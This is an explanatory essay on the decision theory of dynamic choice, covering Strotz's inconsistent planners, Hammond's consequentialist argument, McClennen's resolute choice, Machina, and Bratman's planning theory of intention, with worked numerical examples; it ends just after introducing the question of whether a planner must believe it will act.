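# Resolute choice and plan commitment as alternatives to predicting one's own deviations

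## 1955 to 1976: The planner who will later want something else

Dynamic choice is the branch of decision theory that deals with decisions made in several steps, where each step opens some later options and closes others. Its central difficulty concerns agents whose preferences change along the way. Someone may resolve on Monday to work through Saturday, knowing that when Saturday comes they will prefer to stay in bed. A planner, meaning any human or artificial agent that chooses a course of action over several steps, can forecast its later choices and plan around them, or it can adopt a plan and carry it out. Economists developed the forecasting approach between the 1950s and the 1970s. The philosophers Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman later defended versions of the second approach, and computer scientists have since built agents that commit to plans.

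### Why a planner changes its mind

Most people want good things sooner rather than later, and value a reward more as it comes closer. This upsets a plan only when the value of a near reward climbs faster than the value of a distant one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the usual graph, which plots the present value of a small early reward and a larger late one over time. While both rewards are far off, the agent prefers the larger. Shortly before the small reward becomes available, its curve crosses above the other and the preference reverses. So an agent who wants to save for retirement can intend, every month, to start saving next month, and never save.

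The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when a planner will later want to depart from the original plan. He imagined a consumer with a fixed stock to use up over a fixed period, with no uncertainty. At each moment τ, the consumer ranks consumption plans by adding up the satisfaction at every date t, weighted by λ(t − τ), which depends on how far away the date is. Strotz distinguished a date's distance from its place on the calendar. He might look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same all year. If he cares less about the date because it is months away, the discount shrinks as the date approaches.

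Strotz showed that a consumer who keeps re-evaluating, and meets no surprises, will carry out the plan that looked best at the start only if the discount function is λ(t) = kᵗ, with k a constant, which means discounting all future dates at one constant rate. He called this the harmony case. Under a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a consumer who divides a budget between those two years in 1956 confirms the division a year later. With any other discount function, the consumer will at some point want to depart from the plan. A later choice that does so is a deviation. A planner has dynamic consistency if, at every later step, it chooses what its original plan prescribed.

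Strotz supposed that most people are born without a constant discount rate and overvalue whatever is close in time. His evidence was casual. He cited resolutions that always start next month, the furlough that the US Army gave volunteers on the day they enlisted, and used cars on sale with nothing to pay for two months. The encyclopedia entry cites experiments on humans and other animals that support his view more firmly.

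### Trees, and solving them from the end

Economists compare ways of coping with a shift by drawing the problem as a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events from the first choice to the final outcomes. By convention, squares mark the planner's choices and circles mark chance events. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, defines a plan as a complete specification of what to choose at each future point, whatever chance events occur. Without chance events, a plan is a single path through the tree.

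The standard way to solve a decision tree is backward induction. The planner starts with the last choices and works out what it would choose at each. It replaces each of those choices with its result, moves one step earlier and repeats until it reaches the choice it faces now. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) describes this as a backward recursion that starts from the end points and gives every part of the tree a value.

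Backward induction gives the plan that looks best from the start if the planner's preferences stay the same throughout the decision tree. If they change, it can give a different plan, because it is based on the choices the planner will make with the preferences held at each later point.

### Safe or Start

For example, suppose a planner gives full value to anything it receives immediately and half value to anything it receives later, no matter how much later. At time 0 it chooses between Safe, which brings 8 at time 2, and Start. If it chooses Start, at time 1 it chooses between Quit, which brings 6 immediately, and Continue, which brings 10 at time 2.

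| Course | What arrives | Worth at time 0 | Worth at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, then Continue | 10 at time 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe | 8 at time 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Start, then Quit | 6 at time 1 | 3 | 6 |

Only the value of quitting changes between time 0 and time 1. The planner counts the payoff of 6 at half value at time 0, when it is in the future, and at full value at time 1, when it is immediate. The planner therefore prefers to continue at time 0 but to quit at time 1.

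A constant discount rate would remove the conflict. If each period of delay multiplied value by k, continuing would be worth 10k² and quitting 6k as seen from time 0, and 10k and 6 as seen from time 1. The planner would prefer continuing at both times if k were above 0.6, and quitting at both times if k were below it. An impatient planner of this kind might plan to quit, but it would not quit after planning to continue.

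**The naive planner**, which much of the literature calls myopic, picks the plan it now likes best and does not notice that it will later want to deviate. At time 0 it likes continuing best, so it starts, but at time 1 it quits. It ends up with the worst of the three courses by its time-0 ranking, worth 3, when it could have had 4 by playing safe. Strotz called this planner the spendthrift. His spendthrift reasons correctly about money and satisfaction at each moment, and goes wrong only in assuming that it will follow today's plan.

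The naive planner needs only the decision tree and its current preferences. It assumes that its later self will agree with it, and doesn't predict its later choices. When the assumption is true, as in the harmony case, it does as well as any planner could.

**The sophisticated planner** predicts its later choices and picks the best course given that prediction. It uses backward induction to work out that it would quit at time 1, so Start would yield 3. Safe yields 4, so it chooses Safe. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning, which means finding the best plan "among those that he will actually follow". The sophisticated planner never deviates, because it rejects any plan it would later abandon. But it gives up the best course on offer, even though nothing outside the planner prevents it from following that course.

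What it must know is what it would choose at every later point that its present options could lead to. Here that is a single fact, that it would quit at time 1. In a larger tree there are many such facts, and most of them concern situations that the planner will never be in. This planner takes Safe precisely because of what it would do at time 1 after Start, so it never finds out whether the prediction was right. Errors cost something in both directions. If it wrongly expects to continue, it starts, quits and gets 3, like the naive planner. If it wrongly expects to quit, it settles for 4 when 5 was available. (A planner unsure of its later choice would need a probability instead, a problem that recent work on artificial agents takes up.)

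Strotz reduced this forecast to a simple rule for his consumer, who chooses at every instant. The consumer should replace its true discount function with the constant-rate one that changes equally fast at the present moment, and then maximise. To derive the rule, he let the consumer bind itself over each very short interval, and he remarked in a footnote that all deliberate action involves small precommitments of this kind. So even his planner who foresees its own deviations must be able to carry out what it has just begun.

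**The precommitted planner** uses an outside device to change its later options or their payoffs, so that deviating becomes impossible or unattractive. If the device removes the Quit option at time 0, Start leads to Continue and is worth 5. Without the device, a planner that foresees its own choice gets 4, so it would give up any amount below 1 at time 0 to have the device. A naive planner would give up nothing, because it already expects to continue.

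A penalty for quitting works as well as a lock. At time 1 the planner values quitting at 6 and continuing at 5, so a fine of slightly more than 1, due immediately on quitting, reverses the choice. The planner then continues and never pays the fine.

This planner must also foresee that it would otherwise deviate, or it has no reason to bind itself. If it uses a lock, it needs to know little else about its later preferences, because it will be unable to act on them. If it uses a penalty, it needs to know how strong the later preference will be. For example, a fine of a half would leave quitting worth 5.5, and the planner would quit and pay.

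### Ulysses, Christmas clubs and the cost of a lock

The classic example of precommitment is Odysseus (Ulysses), who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but knew that their song would draw him towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Strotz opened his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey*, but most of his own examples were domestic. He had his university salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used. He also cited insurance policies and Christmas clubs, which were savings plans that paid little interest. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling describes how members of such a club commit to weekly deposits until a date in November. The interest they give up is the price of the commitment, and it corresponds to the amount below 1 in the example.

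Given these advantages, Strotz asked why people do not bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will arise, and that they value keeping their options open. A commitment that stops a planner from quitting on a whim also stops them from quitting for a good reason that nobody foresaw. Often, too, there is no way to make a binding commitment. If binding were always easy and precise, there would be little need for another solution.

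### Hammond's potential addict

The preferences of Strotz's consumer change as time passes. In the best-known example from the economist Peter Hammond's 1976 article on changing tastes, the planner's own first step causes the change. Someone is considering whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Never starting comes second, and addiction is much the worst. But anyone who starts becomes addicted, and an addict prefers carrying on to stopping.

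The tree has the same shape as Safe and Start, though the labels can mislead because, for the addict, stopping is the plan and carrying on is the deviation. The naive agent starts, intending to stop, and ends up addicted. The sophisticated agent foresees that they would not stop, compares addiction with abstinence, and abstains. According to Lotito, Hammond's contribution was to show that it does not matter whether time or the agent's own conduct changes the tastes, as long as a preference reverses and an agent who had anticipated the reversal might have chosen something else.

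Hammond returned to the example in *Rationality in Economics* and drew a stronger conclusion. The person before the first dose and the person after it are in effect two agents with different tastes, and the sophisticated planner succeeds by recognising that it is playing a two-person game against its later self. Hammond also observed that the result depends on how the decision is divided into steps. A potential addict who could choose once and for all among the three outcomes would sensibly take the drug and stop, but a sophisticated agent who must choose in two steps abstains. Likewise, in the choice between Safe and Start, a planner that could settle everything at time 0 would pick Continue.

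Precommitment changes the decision tree instead of solving the original one. Hammond counted it as lateral thinking because Odysseus found an extra option that let him hear the song without a later chance to steer for the rocks. In his 2025 paper, Hammond develops this idea by interpreting the story as a decision tree that grows as the sorceress Circe gives Odysseus her advice in stages. Being tied to the mast was not among his options before she advised him.

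### Whose preferences count

Whether the naive planner does worse than the others depends on which preferences are used to judge it. At time 1, the planner that starts and then quits has what it most wants at that point, worth 6 against 4 for the Safe it passed up, and it doesn't regret starting. Its course looks like the worst of the three only from time 0. Comparing the undiscounted amounts, 10 for continuing, 8 for Safe and 6 for quitting, also puts the naive planner last, but the planner doesn't judge its options that way at either time.

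Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared the planner to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income of an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, with his own view of who deserves what. Each head of the family has a motive to bind his successor, and no outsider can say which brother's wishes are the family's. Strotz suggested that people are good judges of how to divide resources among dates that are all still a couple of years away, and that they might be allowed to bind themselves for that period. He thought the underlying ethical questions were unanswered and perhaps unanswerable.

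### Continuing without a lock

The planner could also take Start and then, at time 1, take Continue even though Quit is still open and carries no fine. Valued at time 0, this plan is worth the full 5, which is more than the sophisticated planner gets, and it doesn't require paying for a lock. A potential addict who did the same would start and then stop, despite preferring by then to carry on. Lotito points out that Hammond's tree allows for such an agent, whom McClennen would later call resolute.

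Strotz had considered this idea and dismissed it in a sentence, writing that it is not rational to go on obeying a plan merely because it was once the best, when it no longer is. An argument supports him. At time 1 the planner compares 6 with 5. If it prefers the 5, its preferences never shifted and there was no problem to solve. If it prefers the 6 but takes the 5, it acts against its current preferences, and its only justification is a decision it made under preferences it no longer has. Backward induction gives that decision no weight because it settles the choice at time 1 by the preferences of time 1 alone. Whether a planner could start a plan and continue it, without merely being stubborn, therefore depends on whether having adopted the plan can itself give it a reason to act.

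## 1985 to 1997: McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen argued that a planner can adopt a plan and carry it out even where it would choose otherwise had it not adopted the plan. He proposed this approach, called resolute choice, in a 1985 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990) developed the idea into a full theory, and he defended it again in a 1997 article on rules. He came to the idea through a dispute about risk, where planners may deviate from their plans even if their tastes don't change, because of how they weigh probabilities.

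### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk. It assigns each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility) and ranks options by their average utility, weighted by probability. Its most contested assumption is the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a planner that prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a chance p of A, with Q otherwise, to the same chance p of B, with Q otherwise. This holds for any Q and any p above zero.

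Lotito reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an early defence of the independence axiom in 1968. Raiffa imagined an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize Q. A white ball lets the player choose between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what Q would have been, and whether a player who states a choice at 8:55, before the draw, should choose differently at 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both must state the same choice for every Q, as the axiom requires.

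Most people's preference changes with Q. When Q is $1 million, they prefer the sure million, since the alternative leaves a 1% chance of getting nothing. When Q is nothing, they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This pair of choices is the Allais paradox.

A related pattern, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, is easier to follow through a decision tree. A planner prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference means u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). The second means 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000) or, dividing by 0.25, 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000). No utilities satisfy both inequalities. Economists call this the common-ratio effect because the second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning cut to a quarter.

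### Hammond's argument from consequences

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, addressed what harm choosing this way does by looking at choices made in steps. He started from the idea that "acts are valued by their consequences". According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond thought that appreciating what this idea implies would resolve much of the controversy over the axioms.

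Hammond (1992) explained in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* that he began with a rule that picks out the acceptable choices at every decision point of every finite decision tree. He required the planner to behave in any remaining part of a tree exactly as if that part were a whole tree. He also required that only consequences matter, so that two trees offering the same consequences with the same probabilities lead to the same results, however the steps are arranged. From these requirements he derived, rather than assumed, a preference ordering, and showed that it obeys the independence axiom. He then derived expected utility by adding the assumption that behaviour varies continuously with probabilities.

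The common-ratio preferences show how the derivation works. Suppose a planner prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Now suppose it has only a 25% chance of reaching that choice and otherwise gets nothing. If it reaches the choice, it faces the original options and takes the 3,000, so its plan gives it a 25% chance of 3,000. The other plan would give it a 20% chance of 4,000. If only consequences matter, the planner must also take the 25% chance of 3,000 when offered these two prospects in a single choice. The same steps work for any A, B, Q and p.

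### Three conditions that cannot all hold

McClennen accepted Hammond's derivation and asked which separate conditions a planner must meet for its conclusion to follow, and whether a rational planner must meet them all. Three conditions matter most, and each planner in the table keeps two of them and gives up the third.

| Condition | What it requires | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | At every later step, the planner still chooses what its original plan prescribed | Naive planner |
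| Agreement between whole plans and steps | The planner ranks plans the same way whether it can settle everything in one choice or must choose step by step | Sophisticated planner |
| Separability | The choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there, not on the past or on branches no longer reachable | Resolute planner |

A planner with the common-ratio preferences cannot satisfy all three conditions. In a single choice it picks the 20% chance of 4,000, so by agreement it should also adopt the step-by-step plan that gives the same chance. By separability, it will take the 3,000 if the chance move allows it to continue. That choice departs from its plan, which violates dynamic consistency. A planner that obeys the independence axiom never faces this conflict.

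Hammond concluded that preferences violating independence must be rejected. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, pointed out that his theorem is also compatible with keeping them, because a planner with such preferences can still be dynamically consistent if it drops separability.

Authors use these terms differently, which has caused some confusion. Hammond used "consequentialism" for the principle that only consequences matter, while other writers use it for separability alone. Etchart-Vincent judges dynamic consistency against the plan the planner would pick in a single choice, so she counts the sophisticated planner as inconsistent. In McClennen's terms that planner is consistent because it does what it planned, even though it gives up the plan it would have picked in a single choice.

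### The common-ratio tree

In the tree as described so far, the planner has nothing to decide before the chance move, so naive and sophisticated planners make the same choice. Both take the 3,000 if they get through, and they differ only in that the naive planner expected to gamble.

McClennen's version, which Lotito sets out with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, adds an early option that distinguishes them. Adapted to the numbers here, it lets the planner decline to enter the tree and instead accept a ticket that pays 3,001 if the chance move goes well and 1 if it goes badly. The ticket is better than a 25% chance of 3,000, but by so little that the planner still prefers a 20% chance of 4,000.

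| Planner | What it does | Chance move goes well (25%) | Chance move goes badly (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, planning to gamble, then takes the sure sum | 3,000 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Accepts the ticket | 3,001 | 1 |
| Resolute | Enters, planning to gamble, and gambles | 80% chance of 4,000 | 0 |

The naive planner turns down the ticket because it prefers the gamble, then abandons the gamble. It ends up with 1 less than the ticket would have paid, whichever way the chance move goes, which is the kind of loss that worried Hammond. The sophisticated planner predicts that it would take the 3,000, so it rules out the gamble and picks the better of the two remaining options. The resolute planner enters and gambles, and so gets the prospect it liked best at the start.

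A resolute chooser has to give up separability. Given a choice between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, it would take the 3,000 if that were the whole problem. When the choice comes up inside the decision tree, it takes the gamble, even though the possible outcomes from that point on are the same.

### Machina and risks already run

The economist Mark Machina recommended the same behaviour on different grounds. Machina (1989) argued in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that separability is the wrong requirement for anyone who rejects the independence axiom. For such a planner, the value of one branch depends on what the other branches hold, and it would be odd to expect that dependence to vanish once chance rules those branches out. He wrote that a risk the planner has run without suffering the bad outcome is gone "in the sense of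 having been consumed", but it still bears on the choice.

His best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to handing it to either directly. She tosses, and Benjamin loses. He asks for another toss, arguing that she still prefers a toss to giving his sister the gift. She refuses because he has had his chance.

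In the common-ratio tree, Machina's method keeps the 75% chance of nothing in the calculation even after the chance move has gone well. The planner still compares a 20% chance of 4,000 with a 25% chance of 3,000, as it did at the start, so it gambles without having to resist any temptation.

Hammond complained that critics of expected utility often overlook how far one can widen the notion of a consequence. On that view the mother doesn't violate the axiom, since a gift that overrides a fair toss is a different consequence from a gift with no toss behind it. The reply is convincing for her because she cares about fairness. It is less convincing for the lottery, where it requires treating 3,000 after a narrow escape as a different consequence from 3,000 without one. If everything that happened along the way can count as part of the consequence, the axiom no longer rules out any behaviour.

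Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's approaches as substantially equivalent, and in the common-ratio tree they are. They differ when no risk is involved. The choice between Safe and Start has no element of chance, so a planner that wants to quit at time 1 has run no risk that could count in favour of continuing, and Machina's method does not apply. McClennen's planner can continue because it takes its earlier plan into account.

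### Does the resolute planner do better?

According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen held that an axiom is a requirement of rationality only if planners who violate it pursue their aims less effectively than they could have. He argued that the resolute planner suffers no such loss, so neither independence nor separability is a requirement. He also made the stronger claim that resolute choice can be better than sophisticated choice by the standards of both the earlier self, which adopts the plan, and the later self, which has to carry it out. He called this intrapersonal optimality and used it to explain why the later self would follow the plan.

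The claim is most convincing where the sophisticated planner pays to bind itself. Suppose that, before the chance move, a firm offers to make the later choice on the planner's behalf for 10 out of any winnings. The sophisticated planner wants the gamble and knows it would otherwise take the 3,000, so it accepts. If it gets through the chance move, it has an 80% chance of 3,990. The resolute planner keeps to the gamble without paying the firm, so at the same point it has an 80% chance of 4,000. Both the earlier self, with a 20% chance of winning, and the later self, with an 80% chance, prefer the larger prize.

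Safe and Start also fits. Continuing was worth 5 and Safe 4 at both times, so both selves prefer the resolute course to the sophisticated one. (At time 1 the planner would like quitting even better, at 6, and that is a separate difficulty.)

The argument fails in the common-ratio tree with the ticket. The earlier self prefers the resolute course, but by the later self's standard the sophisticated planner is better off however the chance move turns out. If it goes well, the sophisticated planner has 3,001 for certain and the resolute planner has an 80% chance of 4,000, and the later self would prefer the 3,001 in a fresh choice. If it goes badly, the sophisticated planner has 1 and the resolute planner has nothing.

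The appeal to mutual gain was meant to show why the later self should give up separability. A defender could reply that the later self shouldn't use its fresh-choice preferences because it is in the middle of a plan, but that reply assumes the later self has already given up separability.

In Hammond's potential addict example, an addict prefers carrying on to stopping, but Hammond does not specify how the addict would rank stopping against never having started. Both selves gain from the resolute plan if the addict would rather have stopped than never started, but only the earlier self gains if the addict would rather never have started.

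To tell whether a plan meets McClennen's condition of serving both selves, a resolute planner must therefore know how its later self will rank the courses of action. The sophisticated planner uses much the same information. A resolute planner must also know whether it will keep to the plan. In Safe and Start, if q is the probability that the planner continues after starting, then starting is worth 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q at time 0. This exceeds the 4 from Safe only if q is more than one half.

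### Cooperation among successive selves

The sophisticated planner predicts what its later selves will do and chooses accordingly. Etchart-Vincent notes that backward induction then gives the same solution as a noncooperative game between separate players.

In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen later summed up his 1990 book as an argument that rational planners can "effectively coordinate with their own future selves". On his account, when the selves see that they all gain by aligning their choices, and would lose that gain if the planner could not act resolutely, each gives up some of what it wants at the moment. The selves need only share what McClennen called a "community of interests", and don't have to be stages of one enduring person in any deep philosophical sense.

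McClennen compared keeping one's own plans with cooperation between people, and used the comparison in both directions. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) he discussed the philosopher David Gauthier, who had concluded that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility at each turn. McClennen's 1997 article added a more practical benefit. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, reads him as saying that plans save scarce resources that a person values both when planning and when acting, and that the planning self and the acting self may both prefer keeping the plan to what they would lose by fighting each other.

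A small game from Lotito's study of interaction shows what cooperation can achieve. A person whose morning and evening preferences differ chooses whether to stop or go on, first in the morning, then in the evening, and again the next morning. Stopping on the first morning leads to outcome d, stopping in the evening to c, stopping on the second morning to b, and never stopping to a. From best to worst, the morning self ranks these outcomes b, a, d, c, and the evening self ranks them a, d, c, b.

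Backward induction starts with the second morning, when the planner would stop and take b. The evening self likes b least, so it would stop before then and take c. The morning self likes c least, so it stops at once and takes d. Yet both selves prefer a to d. If they could rely on each other, they would follow the resolute plan, which is to go on to the end and get a.

Mutual gain doesn't always identify a single plan. If the evening ranking is changed to a, c, b, d, the sophisticated planner still stops at once, but both selves now prefer both a and b to d. The morning self would like to agree on b and the evening self on a. Lotito found that some games have two such outcomes, and suggested that the selves would have to bargain over them. In the game above, the morning self moves last, but the evening self can end the game before then, so moving last may not favour b.

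A more serious difficulty is timing. When two people trade favours, each can hold back until the other has done their part, but a planner's earlier self always moves first. By the time the later self chooses between quitting and continuing, the planner has already started and the later self has had its benefit. It gains from being a self the earlier one could trust, but not from continuing. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates this difference. Etchart-Vincent mentions that selves have an advantage over strangers because they share one mind and cannot hide their intentions from each other. This makes it easier for the earlier self to predict the later one, but it doesn't give the later self a reason to keep its part of the bargain.

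Etchart-Vincent finds such a reason in the psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of private rules. Breaking a resolution once sets a precedent, which gives each later self less reason to hold out. A person who sees this treats every temptation as a test of the whole rule. This reason explains much ordinary willpower but differs from McClennen's. It depends on future consequences, so even a planner that respects separability can act on it. It also requires a series of similar choices, so a planner that will face the common-ratio tree only once has no precedent to protect.

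### What happens when the planner keeps its plan

McClennen did not settle what happens in the resolute planner when it gambles. His text allows at least three readings, and later philosophers classified the possibilities more finely. Lotito's summary, in which the planner "intentionally acts on that resolve" when the plan calls for a choice it disprefers, suggests an inner act of commitment. The planner still wants the 3,000 but gambles anyway, and Etchart-Vincent emphasises that this takes strength of will. Strotz's objection applies fully to this reading, because the planner acts against what it currently prefers.

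McClennen also wrote that the resolute planner takes its first judgment of the plans to be "dispositive of evaluation in the future", meaning that the first judgment settles the later ones. On one reading, adopting the plan changes the later preference, so the planner wants to gamble by the time it has to, and the gamble is not irrational. But this reading doesn't explain how the preference changes, and if planners could change their later preferences simply by deciding to, hardly anyone would need a theory of resolute choice.

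On a further reading, the planner's preferences never change, but they depend on context. It prefers 3,000 to the gamble when it faces the choice without a prior plan, and prefers the gamble when it has planned to gamble. Machina's planner is similar, except that its preferences depend on the risks it has already run instead of on its plan.

A variation on the tree helps distinguish willpower from a preference for the gamble. Suppose that, after the chance move has gone well, the organiser cancels the gamble and hands over 3,000. A planner that was holding itself to the plan by an act of will should be relieved, but one whose preference has changed, or that prefers the gamble in this context, should be disappointed.

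Suppose the planner reaches the later choice without having thought about it beforehand. It has no commitment to keep and no earlier plan that could have changed its preferences, so on the first two readings it takes the 3,000. Machina's planner gambles, because it has run the same risk whether or not it thought ahead. McClennen's answer depends on a passage that Piper singles out, where he allowed that the planner may consider "what one would have resolved to do at some antecedent point", even if it resolved nothing. A planner that chooses this way needs to work out which plan it would have adopted, but it doesn't need to have made a commitment or to remember one.

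Piper concludes that resolute choice is an exercise of reason, not willpower, and can therefore be separated from the benefits McClennen used to justify it. McClennen resisted this because he wanted the justification to rest on what the planner gains. The difference matters in the common-ratio tree with the ticket. If keeping the plan is justified only when both selves gain, the resolute planner has no case for gambling. If it is justified whenever the planner would have adopted the plan at the start, the planner should gamble, although its later self would be better off with the ticket.

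## 1987 to 2018: Bratman's planning theory of intention

McClennen's planner needs resolve because its preferences change and come to oppose its plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman started from a planner whose preferences may never change, but who cannot think everything through at the moment of acting. He set out his theory in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and spent the next thirty years revising its foundations. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. He answers that deliberation takes time and attention, so thinking done early can guide action later. People also need to coordinate their actions with those of other people and with their own at other times.

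Many philosophers had treated an intention as a desire joined to a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Donald Davidson first explained acting with an intention in this way, then saw that his account left out intentions a person has not yet acted on, such as the intention to review a book they haven't opened. Bratman focused mainly on these intentions for the future, treating them as states of mind in their own right and asking what function they serve.

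### A flight on Sunday

Suppose a traveller intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, as Bratman does in one of his examples. Her plan is partial, because she has chosen a flight but hasn't decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. It is also hierarchical, so she can later switch from a cab to a bus without giving up the flight. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes Bratman's 1987 description of plans as "intentions writ large".

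Bratman holds that plans, unlike desires, must meet two demands. Consistency requires a person's plans to fit with each other and with their beliefs. The traveller may want both to take the afternoon limousine to the airport and to spend the afternoon with an old friend, but she can't plan to do both. Means-end coherence requires her to fill in the plan in time, with as much detail about means as she believes it needs at that point. She can leave transport undecided on Wednesday, but she must settle it by late Sunday afternoon.

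Means-end coherence requires her to work out how to reach the airport, and consistency rules out some of the options. Since she has already planned to see her friend, she drops the limousine without weighing its merits. Bratman calls a plan used this way a filter of admissibility. She then compares the remaining options, a cab and a bus, on speed, convenience and cost.

A sophisticated planner using backward induction would work out the choice between cab and bus before committing to the flight. Bratman's planner only has to expect to find some way to the airport. This requires much less prediction, but the filter can exclude a good option. The limousine might have been worth moving the appointment for, but the traveller never considers doing so.

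### When news should reopen a plan

Plans also need to be stable. If the traveller kept asking whether to fly on Sunday, her plan would save her no thought and nobody could rely on her. But Bratman thinks intentions can be revoked, so he has to say when a planner should reconsider whether to carry out a plan.

Suppose a traveller plans to take a cab to the airport. If the airline cancels her flight, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she cannot do. If she learns that her friend is also going to the airport, she has one more reason to keep her plan. The difficult cases lie in between, such as when she hears that fares have gone up or that a new express train runs to the airport. She can still take the cab, but the case for it is weaker. Bratman calls news of this sort a prima facie trigger of reconsideration.

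Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what is best given present information. On that view the planner has no reason to stick with an intention once the information changes. Bratman replied that reconsidering takes time and effort. The traveller may have told her husband when to meet her, and each alternative to the cab needs checking against arrangements like this. He drew on Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), his work with two AI researchers on agents with limited time to reason. If reconsidering would change the plan, the planner should also ask whether the gain from the change would outweigh the time and trouble of reconsidering. If looking into the train takes 8 in time and trouble and switching gains the traveller 5, she does better to take the cab, even though she would have chosen the train had she started from scratch.

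She can't check this every time, because checking is itself a form of deliberation. Bratman held that people mostly rely on habits of reconsideration, which lead them to reopen some questions and leave others closed without deciding to. Suppose reopening the transport question always loses the traveller 8, and one time in four it leads to a change worth 20. On average she gains 5 and loses 8 by reopening it, so she does better with a habit of leaving such questions closed, although one time in four she misses a net gain of 12.

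Bratman's account therefore has two tiers. He judges a habit by its expected long-run effect on how well the planner satisfies her rational desires, and requires only that this effect pass a suitable threshold. It is reasonable to act on an intention if the planner had good reason to form it and a reasonable habit then kept her from reconsidering it. Bratman also considers how habits affect coordination. A husband who knows that the traveller seldom reconsiders her plans can set off for the airport without waiting for a call.

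Makowski objects that the theory gives too much weight to leaving plans alone, and proposes that plans should also be flexible enough to suit an unstable environment. The arithmetic partly supports him. If reopening the question led to a change worth 20 half the time, the average gain of 10 would exceed the 8 lost by reopening it, so reopening would be the better habit. But Bratman's own test already gives that result without a further norm. Makowski's proposal adds more where people drop intentions without reconsidering them, a case that Bratman left aside.

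### A good rule in a bad instance

Any theory that justifies rules by their benefits faces an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. A rule of keeping promises may have the best consequences overall, even if breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good. Someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences then seems to have no reason to keep that promise. Smart called keeping it "superstitious rule-worship".

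The traveller can face the same problem. Suppose it is obvious to her this Sunday that the train is worth 20 more than the cab, so reconsidering would leave her 12 better off. Her habit of not reopening the question is good on average, but following it now would be a mistake. Bratman's answer was that a planner must reconsider if the benefit of doing so is obvious to it and it has no special reason to distrust its own judgment. The benefits of a habit justify following it when the case is unclear or the planner doesn't stop to think, but they don't oblige the planner to ignore a loss it can plainly see.

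If the traveller has drunk several glasses of wine with her friend and it now seems obvious that she should stay until Monday, she may have reason to distrust that judgment. To use this exception for distrust, a planner has to know when its judgment is poor. That knowledge is part of its self-model, the information it holds about its own future choices, abilities or reliability.

Bratman placed his view among six positions on why a planner may reasonably keep a plan when new information seems to count against it.

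| Position | Why the planner may keep the plan |
|---|---|
| Interim report (Davidson) | The reasons for the act still outweigh the reasons against it |
| Interim report with costs | Reconsidering would cost more than it gained |
| Restricted habits | A habit that responds well to those costs has kept the question closed |
| Restricted habits with coordination (Bratman) | The same, and the habit also helps the planner coordinate |
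| Unrestricted habits (McClennen, as Bratman reads him) | A beneficial policy applies even where dropping the plan is obviously better |
| Intrinsic stability | Intending is in itself a commitment to act |

McClennen argued in 1990 that Bratman's framework supports resolute choice. He reasoned that if the gains from coordination can justify a habit, so can the gains from coordinating with one's own future self. Bratman accepted that such gains count but refused to extend the habit to cases where planners can see that they would do better from then on by abandoning the plan.

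The choice between Safe and Start shows the disadvantage of this refusal. At time 1, quitting is worth 6 and continuing 5, and the planner can easily see this. On Bratman's 1992 account, the planner should then quit unless it has reason to distrust its impatience, so a planner that foresees this should choose Safe. The habits Bratman describes protect a plan against doubtful second thoughts, but they don't give the planner the 5 that a resolute planner gets.

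Bratman thought that the answer might be different for a machine. A designer who wants an effective system can compare strategies of reconsideration by their long-run results and build in the best one, which might be resolute choice. This avoids Smart's objection because the designer judges the rule and the machine carries it out, so neither has to justify the rule by its benefits and then refuse to judge the act in the same way. A machine that could examine the justification for its own rules would face the objection just as a person does.

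### Must a planner believe that it will act?

Whether keeping a plan is an alternative to predicting one's own behaviour depends partly on whether people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it.

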